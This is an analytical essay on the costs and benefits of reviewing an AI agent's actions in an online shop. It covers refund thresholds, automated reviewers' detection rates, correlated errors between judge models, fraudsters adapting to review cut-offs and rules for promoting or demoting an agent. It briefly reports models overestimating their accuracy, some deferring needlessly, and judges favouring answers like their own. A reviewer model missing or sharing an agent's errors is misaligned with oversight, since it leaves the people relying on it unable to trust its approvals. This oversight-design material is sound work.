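The shop can test an automated reviewer with the same kind of planted requests it uses to test its clerks. It can use far more of them than it could with clerks, who need breaks and may become suspicious of their colleagues. The set should contain plausible errors, such as a refund on the wrong order, and an equal number of harmless requests that look similar, so the shop can also measure false blocks.

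Each request should go through the reviewer several times. Gomes and McPeak found that when their reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four, the policy or prompt was usually unclear. In the shop, if the reviewer sometimes allows a €40 refund for a late parcel and sometimes blocks it, the refund policy may not define "late". The shop would then need to define it before counting either answer as an error.

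## Calculating when review is worth its cost

Every review takes time or money, and no reviewer stops every harmful action. The shop can use one calculation to work out which actions are worth reviewing. It needs six figures:

- *V*, the value of a correct action, meaning what the shop gains when the agent handles a case properly instead of leaving it to a clerk
- *p*, the chance that a proposed action is harmful
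- *L*, the loss if a harmful action goes through
- *d*, the detection rate
- *f*, the false-block rate
- *c*, the cost of one review

### The three options

The agent can act alone or after a review, or a person can do the work. Each option has an expected value, which is its average value per action.

| Option | Expected value per action |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* |
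| The agent acts after review | (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c* |
| A person does the work | 0 |

If the agent acts alone, the shop gains *V* when the action is harmless and loses *L* when it is harmful. With review, the shop loses *L* only when the reviewer misses a harmful action, but it also forgoes *V* when the reviewer blocks a harmless one, and it pays *c* for every review. Leaving the work to a clerk is worth zero because *V* measures the gain over that option. The shop should choose the option with the highest value.

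Review is better than letting the agent act alone when

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fV*

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the value of the harmless actions it blocks.

### Earlier versions of the rule

The idea is much older than AI agents. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that may decline to answer. If declining carries a fixed penalty, such a classifier should answer only when its confidence is high enough. Under the rule in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980), a doctor withholds treatment if the disease is unlikely, treats without further testing if it is very likely, and orders a test if the probability is in between.

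In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied similar reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value. Users could also set the cut-off probabilities themselves. Horvitz points out that cut-offs chosen this way still imply a set of costs and benefits. The shop's tiers also imply a set of costs and benefits, even if nobody has written them down.

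These rules mostly leave out how good the person is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that a system should consider the weaknesses of whoever takes over. In their example, a model that is poor at recognising one type of skin cancer should make the prediction despite its uncertainty if the doctor is even worse at it. Mozannar and Sontag likewise conclude that, when only accuracy matters, the system should defer only if the expert is at least as likely to be right.

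*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tests the full rule with a gate that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The operator first fills in a table of losses, such as 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for an unnecessary question. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the table implies that the robot should act only when an instruction has more than an 18/19 chance, or about 95%, of being clear. The gate approved none of 142 unsafe test instructions. On household instructions its average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the main alternatives. Its advantage was less consistent in new settings, and the tests covered decisions about written instructions, not moving robots. Derner says that the losses "state a preference rather than an estimate", so the results show that a gate can follow a table of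 losses, but they don't show whether the table is right.

### The shop's refunds

Suppose a correctly handled refund is worth €4 to the shop, 2% of proposed refunds are harmful, and a review costs €1.50. Suppose also that the clerk stops 80% of harmful refunds and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, and that the shop loses the amount refunded whenever a harmful refund goes through.

With these figures, acting alone is worth €3.92 − 0.02*L*, and acting after review is worth €2.34 − 0.004*L*. The table shows the results for three refund sizes.

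| Refund | Agent acts alone | Agent acts after review | Person does the work | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €3.12 | €2.18 | €0 | Act alone |
| €150 | €0.92 | €1.74 | €0 | Review |
| €700 | −€10.08 | −€0.46 | €0 | Person |

The agent should issue refunds of up to about €99 on its own and ask for approval for those between €99 and about €585, and a person should handle larger ones. On a €40 refund, review prevents an average loss of €0.64 but costs €1.58, including the cost of blocking harmless refunds. Above €585, the harmful refunds that the clerk misses cost more than the agent saves.

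If the clerk catches only 13.6% of harmful refunds, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, review is never the best option. The agent then acts alone up to €196, and a person handles everything larger. This doubles the amount that the agent should pay out unsupervised, even though the agent is no safer, because review is no longer a useful alternative.

For review to be the best option at any size of refund, the detection rate must satisfy

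*d* > *f* + *c* / ((1 − *p*)*V*)

With the shop's figures, the minimum is about 40%. The size of the refund doesn't appear in this condition, so a larger refund can't make a poor reviewer worthwhile. The cost of checking relative to the value of the agent's work matters much more. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that in regulated firms, a tool can pay for itself under full review if checking is much cheaper than doing the work, but not if checking takes nearly as much effort. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) finds that as the cost of asking a person rises, a robot should ask less often and eventually stop asking.

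An automated reviewer makes *c* very small, but it still has to stop a larger share of harmful actions than of harmless ones. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode's reviewer blocked 29.7% of the harmful actions it saw and 31.9% of the harmless ones. A reviewer with those rates would be useless to the shop even if it were free. If the reviewer instead matched Anthropic's own figures, blocking 83% of overeager actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, and each review cost an assumed two cents, automated review would be worth its cost for any refund above about €2. The shop therefore needs to measure both rates on its own cases before it buys a reviewer.

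The thresholds move a lot when one of the shop's figures changes.

| Change | Agent acts alone up to | Agent asks up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | €99 | €585 |
| 0.5% of proposed refunds are harmful | €395 | €2,400 |
| 5% are harmful | €39 | €222 |
| The clerk catches 60% | €132 | €293 |
| The clerk catches 95% | €83 | €2,342 |
| A review costs €3 | €192 | €210 |

The shop's current tiers require a clerk to approve every refund up to €50, which is stricter than the calculation supports. For a €50 refund, approval is worth its cost only if more than about 3.9% of proposed refunds are harmful. The shop hasn't measured this rate, so it may be that high. *V* is also a guess until the shop knows how much time the agent saves.

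Treating a person's work as error-free is another simplification, because clerks make mistakes too. If a clerk working alone wrongly paid 0.2% of refunds, the upper threshold would double to about €1,171. Review lets through a fifth of the harmful 2%, or 0.4% of all proposed refunds, so if the clerk wrongly paid 0.4% or more, the agent with review would be better than the clerk for refunds of any size.

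### A file for an unknown address

Suppose the shop considers letting the agent send files to unknown addresses, for example when a customer wants documents sent to an accountant. Assume that 0.5% of these requests are harmful and that each harmful one costs €50,000, because the file could contain many customers' details. The other figures stay the same.

If the agent acts alone, the shop loses an average of €246 per file. If a clerk reviews the requests and catches 80% of the harmful ones, the shop still loses about €48. The clerk would have to catch about 99% for the shop to break even. OpenAI's automated reviewer stopped more than 99% of attacks, but only on a narrow synthetic set, and the shop has no reason to expect a clerk reading plausible customer requests to do as well.

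The shop should therefore bar the agent from sending such files. A clerk can still send one after confirming the request with the customer. This conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures, because review by the same clerk would break even only if the loss were below about €2,400, or the chance of harm were below about one in 4,100 instead of one in 200.

### Detection and cost are not fixed

The formula treats *d* and *c* as separate constants, but a reviewer who spends longer usually catches more. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model checking drafts that another model had written. The checker caught 32% of the planted defects with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup therefore raised the detection rate much more than the average later one did, although the study tested only 25 defective drafts at each number of lookups.

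The shop could vary its reviews in the same way. Suppose a quick look costs €0.50 and catches 40% of harmful refunds, while a full check costs €1.50 and catches 80%. The quick look is the best option for refunds from about €72 to €125, and the full check from there to €585. With the quick look available, review starts at a lower amount than with the full check alone. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* finds a similar bias in medicine. Treating a test's error rates as fixed, when doctors could adjust the cut-off for a positive result, leads to too little testing.

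The detection rate also has to cover the whole process. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food assistance programme, assumes that an AI system flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of those flagged. Together, the two steps correct 64% of detectable errors and miss the types of error that the system can't detect. If the shop's clerk saw only refunds that a model had flagged, with the same success rates, the range in which review pays would shrink from €99–€585 to about €123–€325, before counting any saving from fewer reviews.

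Reviewing one task makes others wait longer, so *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost for each minute of review. On the day a carrier loses a van of parcels, a review that normally costs €1.50 might cost €3 because forty other customers are waiting, and at that price review is hardly ever worthwhile. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if the clerk can't check everything, the best policy is to start with the cases where review saves the most on average. For the shop, those would usually be the largest refunds that look suspicious, not the ones that arrived first.

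### When the chance of harm is a guess

The calculation's most obvious weakness is that the shop doesn't know *p*. A record with no harmful requests gives only an upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule to surgeons that after *n* cases without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one in 4,100 file requests were harmful, the shop would need about 12,000 harmless ones in a row.

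*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that putting the upper limit into the formula for safety can backfire. After 150 harmless refunds, the upper limit is 2%, which gives the thresholds of €99 and €585. If the true rate were 0.1%, review wouldn't be worth its cost until almost €2,000, so the shop would waste reviews on most of its larger refunds. The paper recommends using all the available information and the full range of uncertainty instead of a deliberately pessimistic figure. In practice, the shop can start from the break-even rate, which is 3.9% for a €50 refund, and judge whether the true rate is above or below it. This is easier than estimating the rate exactly.

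Asking the agent how confident it is would be a poor substitute. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Two models tended to act even when they were right only a little more than half the time, while others tended to refer decisions to a person even when they were right over 90% of the time.

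Telling models how heavily errors would be penalized helped only some of them. One small model's share of correct choices barely changed, from 62.0% to 63.9%, when it was told that an error would be penalized four times as heavily as asking. It reached 78.8% when it could also reason at length. Training the model to do the calculation worked almost perfectly, but only when it was given its true accuracy. Without that figure, the model used an invented one, and its score dropped to about 84%. The tested models were mostly small, and newer ones may estimate better. Still, the comparison is simple arithmetic, so the shop's program can do it with rates the shop has measured.

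When the agent acts alone, the shop no longer learns whether a review would have helped. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the agent ask for help on a small random share of the cases it would otherwise handle alone. By the formula, each of these reviews costs more than it saves, but the shop can use them to check whether the formula's figures are still right.

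### Rare losses

An expected value is an average, so it can be positive even when one possible loss would be more than the shop could survive. Suppose an action has a one in 50,000 chance of costing €50,000. The expected loss is only €1, so with the shop's other figures, the agent should act alone under the rule, for an average gain of €3. Over 10,000 such actions, the expected gain is €30,000, but there is an 18% chance of at least one €50,000 loss. A large retailer could absorb that loss, but a small shop might have to close and would then miss the later gains that the average includes.

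The figures for rare losses are also the least reliable. The shop has records of wrong refunds but probably none of a leak that exposed all its customers, so both the probability and the loss are guesses. In the file example, those two guesses contribute €250 to the calculation and everything else contributes a few euros.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the harm from an unreviewed action as rising with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. If the shop's agent enters a wrong address, for instance, a later reply, return label and refund may all depend on it, so judging each action separately would undercount the harm. Under this model, reviewing some actions but not all can be best when the expected harm from one unreviewed action is lower than the cost of reviewing it.

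### Attackers choose the case

The formula treats *p* as a property of the emails, but dishonest customers can adapt to the shop's rule. If refunds below €99 go through without review, people who learn this will claim €98. If 10% of claims that size became harmful, the agent would lose the shop an average of €6.20 on each claim, even though the threshold was correct when the shop set it.

Researchers have argued about this problem in connection with terrorism. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises multiplying those three quantities to decide which American infrastructure to protect. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that attackers often know things the defender doesn't, so the defender can't produce valid probabilities for what the attackers will do. According to SecurityInfoWatch's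 *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox proposed instead that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence on that basis.

These objections don't rule out weighing costs and benefits. *Benefit cost analysis for counter terorrism* describes a method in which a defence can change the probability of an attack, as well as the chance of detecting it and the damage it does. The shop could likewise estimate *p* for each rule it is considering, but it would have to guess how fraudsters will react, which is harder than counting past errors.

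The shop's caps on refunds don't depend on such a guess, because they limit a day's losses to €1,000 however fraudsters behave. The shop therefore has good reason to keep them, even though the calculation allows refunds of up to €99 without review. Reviewing a random share of small refunds would also make it harder for fraudsters to find an amount that escapes review.

### Reviewers can share the agent's mistakes

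The detection rate should be the share of this agent's errors that the reviewer catches, which may be lower than the share it catches of errors in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges marked wrong answers as correct when those answers matched their own. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the judge's own provider or family.

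Using another company's model as the reviewer may help less than expected. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 33% on a question with three wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. These results come mostly from test questions, so they don't show how often a reviewer would approve a bad refund that an agent proposed.

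This matters most when the shop combines reviewers to reach a high detection rate. Two reviewers who each catch 90% of harmful files would together catch 99% if their misses were independent, which is almost enough to break even on the file. If the second caught only half of what the first missed, they would together catch 95%, and the shop would lose about €10 per file before paying the second reviewer.

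### Harm to other people

Horvitz's rule counts only the value to the user, and the shop's version counts only the shop's gains and losses. If the agent reveals a customer's address to someone who is stalking her, most of the harm falls on the customer. Suppose a leak costs the shop €500 in apologies and staff time but costs the customers €20,000. With a 0.5% chance of harm and an 80% detection rate, review is the best option by the shop's own figures, with an average gain of €1.90 per action. When the customers' losses are included, the action loses about €18 on average even with review, so the shop should bar it.

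Adding other people's losses to *L* is better than ignoring them, but doesn't fully answer the objection. The shop would still be saving itself a few euros by exposing people to a risk they never agreed to. Compensation is a reasonable remedy for a late refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address.

### When to forbid an action outright

A fixed prohibition avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on *p* or *d*. The shop's program refuses the action whatever the email contains, so an attacker gains nothing by finding more convincing wording or waiting until the clerk is tired. It also requires no review.

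*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first refuses forbidden actions, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that policy should define high-impact actions by naming particular tools, because a model shouldn't have to guess them from the wording of a request. In the shop, software can check the rule "no files to unmatched addresses" because it names a tool and a condition, whereas "no dangerous files" would leave the decision to the model.

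Prohibitions can become too broad. A formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sends every irreversible action to a person, however likely it is to succeed. For the shop, that would include every templated reply about a late parcel, where a mistake does little harm. The shop should reserve prohibitions for actions that meet three conditions: the possible loss is very large or falls on other people, a stranger can trigger the action, and the agent saves little by doing it. Sending files to unknown addresses meets all three. A €40 refund meets only the second. Anyone can ask for one, but the shop bears the loss and the daily cap limits it.

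For losses that build up gradually, a budget may work better than a ban. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) compares fixed caps on single actions with a system that charges each action against a budget. If the budget is too small for an action, the system switches to a safer alternative, such as showing a proposed change without making it, or asks a person. The shop's limit of 20 refunds a day is a simple version, though it counts a €5 refund the same as a €50 one. A daily budget of €1,000 would allow more small refunds with the same maximum loss.

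A ban still costs money, because honest customers sometimes need files sent elsewhere. If ten of them asked each day, a clerk would send the files and the shop would give up about €40 a day in possible savings. Letting the agent send them after review would cost an average of about €476 a day at the assumed figures.

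## Starting small when the return is unclear

The shop has only guessed *V*, the value of a correctly handled action, which it needs to calculate when review pays. It can't take the figure from other companies, because many report that AI saves time but few have measured the money gained. The shop can run a limited trial to measure *V*, as long as it decides beforehand when to stop.

### What companies report

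*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%.

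These figures cover different groups and different technology. The 37% includes smaller organisations, where the share scaling agents stayed at 22%, and it counts every kind of AI, including chatbots. Companies that began scaling agents this spring may also not have seen the results yet. The survey shows that wider use of agents has not yet coincided with more companies reporting a profit from AI, but it doesn't show that agents are unprofitable.

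Software development offers better measurements because programmers' work leaves public records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all generations of tools up to autonomous agents combined, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

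Demirer and colleagues attribute this shrinking effect to the human steps that follow coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. The shop could face the same bottleneck. An agent that writes a reply in seconds closes few extra cases if the reply then waits two hours for a clerk. The percentages may not apply to customer support, and the study measured software quality only indirectly.

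Other estimates vary widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6%, with the gains going mainly to experienced developers. In a randomised trial from 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked about 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is a reason to be careful with the McKinsey survey, in which 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. The shop should time its clerks instead of asking them whether the agent helps.

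Some evidence suggests gains in work like the shop's. In the McKinsey survey, nearly two in five respondents whose organisations use AI in service operations reported lower costs there, mostly by 10% or less. Demirer and colleagues report that earlier studies of AI at work, including in customer support, mostly found productivity gains of 15–50%. Most of those studies tested chatbots and autocomplete tools, which help a person do the work but take no actions themselves.

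Suppliers' own reports tend to measure something narrower than the value of the work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This shows that people wait less, but not that the extra work is worth anything. The report also describes limits that satisfied customers set. Engineers at two of the three companies it covers still personally approve messages to other people, which make up most of what the shop's agent produces.

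### What oversight costs

According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, human oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, account for another 20–25%. These percentages leave out fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey doesn't publish the calculation or say how many banks it covers, so the widely repeated oversight figure is a consultant's estimate for one kind of work in a heavily regulated industry.

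If the proportions are roughly right, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by at least 35%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by at most 12.5%. A company that wants a cheaper agent should therefore try to reduce the cost of its reviews before it looks for a cheaper model. Agents can still save money when people oversee them. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, the cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents.

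### Does an uncertain benefit call for review?

Requiring human approval is a poor way to deal with an uncertain return, though a cautious company might require it for any action whose benefit is poorly established. The shop did this when it sorted its actions into tiers and had a clerk approve every small refund. The clerk judges whether each refund is right, but the shop still doesn't know whether having an agent handle refunds is worth the expense, and each approval adds €1.50 to that expense.

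Suppose the shop plans to let the agent take 100,000 actions of some kind. Either the agent suits the work and each action gains the shop €6 on average, or it doesn't and each action loses €4 on average. The shop considers both equally likely. After a trial of 2,000 actions, the shop knows which is true and either continues or stops. The table shows the totals, assuming review costs €1.50 per action.

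| Plan | If actions gain €6 | If actions lose €4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take all 100,000 actions | €600,000 | −€400,000 | €100,000 |
| Trial without review, then continue or stop | €600,000 | −€8,000 | €296,000 |
| Trial with review, then continue without it or stop | €597,000 | −€11,000 | €293,000 |
| Trial with review, then continue with it or stop | €450,000 | −€11,000 | €219,500 |

The trial nearly triples the expected total, because the shop loses €8,000 instead of €400,000 if the agent proves unsuitable. Review during the trial lowers the total by €3,000. An uncertain value is therefore a good reason to start small, but it doesn't by itself justify review.

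Review is worthwhile in the trial only if it prevents at least €3,000 of harm that stopping can't undo. Suppose some harmful actions cost €500 each, on top of the ordinary losses in the table, and the clerk stops 80% of them. Review is then worthwhile if the trial would include eight or more such actions without it. If the harm were instead a €50,000 leak, an 8% chance of one during the trial would be enough to justify review. Leaving such actions to a clerk might be better still under the rule that compares the agent acting alone, review, and a person doing the work.

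The one good argument left for the cautious rule is that review also produces information. A clerk who sees every refund will quickly notice if the agent pays in the wrong currency, a fault that could affect every copy of the agent. But instead of reviewing all 2,000 actions to find it, the shop can review the first 100 at a cost of €150, then audit a random sample for rarer errors.

The example also assumes that 2,000 actions are enough to show whether the actions gain or lose money on average. Whether they are enough depends on how much the value of individual actions varies. If the standard deviation is €50, the average over 2,000 actions will usually be within about €2 of the true average, which is close enough to easily distinguish a gain of €6 per action from a loss of €4. A trial of 200 actions would reduce the loss in the bad case to €800. But if the shop continued whenever the trial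 average was above €1, halfway between the two possibilities, it would make the wrong choice about 8% of the time, and the expected total would fall to about €260,000.

Rare, large losses are much harder to measure. They could raise the standard deviation to €500, and even a trial of 2,000 actions would then lead the shop to the wrong conclusion about a third of the time. A trial can show whether the agent usually brings in more than it costs, but a good result provides little evidence about the risk of a leak that happens once in 50,000 actions.

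### The value of being able to stop

The trial is worth so much because the shop can still change its mind. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher examined the choice between preserving a wild area and permanently developing it, when nobody knows exactly what preserving it is worth. If people expect to learn more later, leaving the area alone has extra value because they can still develop it afterwards. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

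The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn. Hanemann (1989) shows in *Information and the concept of option value* that it can't exceed the value of the information in the whole decision. He adds that some of the conclusions change if partial development is possible.

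A trial is such an intermediate level, but unlike in Arrow and Fisher's case, the shop learns by acting. It would learn little about how its own customers respond to the agent by waiting a year. In the example, knowing the answer in advance would be worth €200,000 compared with taking all 100,000 actions without knowing it, and the trial provides €196,000 of that.

The shop can lose this advantage by making commitments it can't reverse. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the environmental idea of option value relates to irreversible business investment. For the shop, such a commitment would be signing a three-year contract for the agent or dismissing the clerks before the trial ends. If it can't go back to the old arrangement, it can't avoid the losses that the trial reveals.

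Irreversible actions also stay irreversible during a trial. Under the earlier assumption that 0.5% of requests to send files to unknown addresses are harmful, a trial of 2,000 such requests would include ten harmful ones, each causing a loss of €50,000. Limited trials suit actions whose worst loss is already small, so the shop should keep its caps and prohibitions in place during any trial.

### Running the trial

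1. Set a baseline. The shop sends half of the suitable cases to the agent and half to the clerks, chosen at random, and records the time spent, the errors and how often customers write again about the same problem. A carrier strike or a busy December then affects both halves. Comparing this month with last month would be easier, but the shop couldn't tell whether the agent or the season had made the difference.
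2. Count the full cost of each resolved case. This includes model fees, maintenance, review, audits, wrong payments and the time clerks spend correcting mistakes. The shop should list fixed costs separately, because a small trial spreads them over few cases. In one example from McKinsey, an agent that handled 2,500 new customers a year cost $10,000–15,000, or $4–6 each. With twice as many customers, the cost was $3–4 each.
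3. Write down the stopping rule before the first action. The shop might stop immediately if the agent reveals a customer's data or if losses reach €10,000, and otherwise decide after 2,000 actions. If it looked at the results every day and expanded the agent's work after the first good week, it would be more likely to mistake luck for value.
4. Have someone else audit the approved actions. A person who didn't approve them checks a random sample against the carrier's records and the refund policy. The audit should wait a few weeks, since a "missing" parcel may turn up and a customer may complain late. If 200 audited refunds include no harmful one, the harmful share of approved refunds is probably below 1.5%.

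The audit also measures the reviewers. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that banks need evidence of where a checkpoint catches material problems, changes the proposed action or only causes delay. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the shop can record all three with almost no extra work. If the clerks approve 500 refunds and change none, the audit can show whether the refunds needed no changes or the clerks missed problems.

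### When the clerk's approval can end

After a successful trial, the shop may want to promote an action to a tier with less supervision. Data Science Dojo's *Graduated autonomy for AI agents* treats a consistently high approval rate as evidence that an action could be promoted. This advice is common but risky, because the high rate could come from a clerk who approves requests without reading them, as Anthropic suspects many Claude Code users do.

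A count of audited actions is better evidence because the shop can apply the rule of three, the surgeons' rule described earlier. If *n* independent proposals include no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A short record proves little about an agent's reliability. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises the practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the chance that the next action will fail. Taneja and Weber propose that the operator first choose a tolerable failure rate and then calculate how many clean runs it requires: 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. Their company sells software that controls agents in this way, but the arithmetic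 doesn't depend on the product.

The shop can take the tolerable rate from its own costs. Suppose it let the agent propose €300 refunds, which only clerks can issue at present, and had a clerk approve each one. With the earlier figures, review and acting alone are equally good when

*p* × 0.8 × €300 = €1.50 + (1 − *p*) × 0.02 × €4

This gives a break-even *p* of about 0.66%, so the shop would need about 455 clean refunds before it could drop the review. At an assumed two a day, that would take more than seven months. For a €50 refund, the break-even rate is 3.9%, and about 75 clean refunds would be enough. At 20 a day, the shop would have them in four days, though it would still have to wait for late complaints.

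Even a good agent may fail to produce such a record. If 0.1% of its proposals were harmful, it would have only a 63% chance of getting through 455 without a failure. Taneja and Weber reset the count to zero after any rejected action, which they concede takes many approvals. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 clean ones in a row. The shop could instead keep its count after a failure and require more evidence. With one harmful refund, the upper limit is about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would need about 720 refunds in total.

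The shop could also aim for less automation at first. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) finds that certifying a modest level of automation can take fewer expert evaluations than certifying the best possible rule, and that a rule is easier to certify if its error rate is far below the limit. The shop might first promote only refunds for parcels the carrier has confirmed lost. These refunds would probably include fewer errors, so a clean record would be more likely.

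For rare actions, promotion may not save enough to cover the cost of the audits. If each audit of a €300 refund cost €5, auditing 455 of them would cost €2,275. Dropping the clerk's review saves at most €1.58 per refund, so the shop would need another 1,440 refunds to recover the money, which would take about two years at two a day.

### What a clean record can hide

The figure of 455 holds only if somebody recognises every harmful refund. Without an audit, the shop would know only about the ones its clerk refused. After about 570 refunds without a single justified refusal, the shop could conclude that the clerk's review catches too little to be worth its cost, but not that the agent is safe. If 5% of proposals were harmful and the clerk noticed one in ten, the review would cost slightly more than it saved, but an agent acting alone would lose the shop about €11 per refund. In that case a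 person should issue the refunds.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, recognise this problem in their scheme, which promotes an agent when people rarely correct it. They too recommend planting test cases. For promotion, they also require the correction rate to have fallen since an earlier period. Taken literally, this condition would rule out promoting an agent that never needed correction, because its rate can't fall below zero.

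The record also comes from a period when a clerk was reviewing the refunds. If the shop counts only wrong payments as failures, a clean record may reflect the clerk's skill in catching bad proposals before they did damage. Taneja and Weber say they know of no way to solve this problem using approval records alone. Counting every harmful proposal, including those the clerk refused, helps account for the agent's own mistakes, but it doesn't show how customers will behave once nobody is checking.

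Fraudsters make this gap larger. Some may have held off while a clerk was reading claims, and they may start once refunds go through within seconds. A record of 455 honest claims contains almost no information about an email someone writes next month to exploit the new arrangement.

Clean runs may also be less independent than they look. If a carrier loses a van with 100 of the shop's parcels, the agent may issue 100 correct refunds, but it has handled the same situation 100 times. The shop should count those refunds as one case, or at least require the record to cover several months and different kinds of claim.

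A promotion also means accepting regular small losses. At the break-even rate of 0.66%, 1,000 unreviewed refunds of €300 would include six or seven harmful ones and cost the shop about €2,000. That loss is acceptable if skipping the reviews saves as much, but the manager who approves the promotion should expect it. A company that promotes many kinds of action will also promote some wrongly. If 100 kinds each had a failure rate exactly at its limit, about five would pass a 95% test.

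### Updates to the agent

Evidence about an agent applies only to the version that produced it. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent's authority shouldn't automatically survive a relevant change to its model, instructions, tools or memory. This is a serious obstacle when evidence accumulates slowly. McKinsey notes that companies often have to adjust working agents every couple of days. If each adjustment reset the count, the shop would never collect 455 refunds at two a day.

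A more practical approach is to test an update against the version it replaces. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a procedure for agents that modify themselves, and it would also work for updates from a supplier:

1. Freeze the new version, so that nobody changes it during the test.
2. Collect fresh audit data on it.
3. Check that it improves at least one goal set in advance, and that no protected ability has become worse by more than an agreed margin.
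4. Confirm that it meets the company's other rules, such as its permissions.
5. Let it handle a small, limited share of real work before adopting it fully.

For the third step, the shop could replay several hundred old refund requests in an afternoon without paying anyone. The test should include cases that earlier versions never processed, because developers may have adjusted the new version until it passed the old test cases. Good results would justify a cautious start with real customers but couldn't show how the new version will respond to new attacks.

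### When to restore approval

Weber and Taneja require both evidence and a recorded human decision to promote an agent, but software demotes it automatically when quality falls. This difference makes sense because demoting a good agent costs the shop €1.50 per refund in unnecessary reviews, while failing to demote a bad one can cost €300 each time.

A single error needn't cause a demotion, since demoting the agent after every error would move it back and forth between tiers. The shop can recalculate the upper limit instead. Suppose the agent has completed 455 refunds with approval and another 455 without. One harmful refund among the 910 gives a limit of about 0.52%, still below the break-even rate of 0.66%. Two raise it to about 0.69%, and the shop should then require the clerk's approval again. The shop should also run the calculation on recent refunds alone, because a long good record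 can hide a sudden change.

Other triggers don't need a count, as the table shows.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent reveals a customer's data | Clerks take over the action until the shop finds the cause |
| The model, the instructions or a tool changes | A clerk approves again until the new version passes its tests |
| Several claims share an address, an amount or unusual wording | A clerk approves all similar claims |
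| The carrier's scans or the activity log are unavailable | A clerk approves until they return |
| Clerks miss too many planted test cases | The shop suspends promotions and audits recent approvals |

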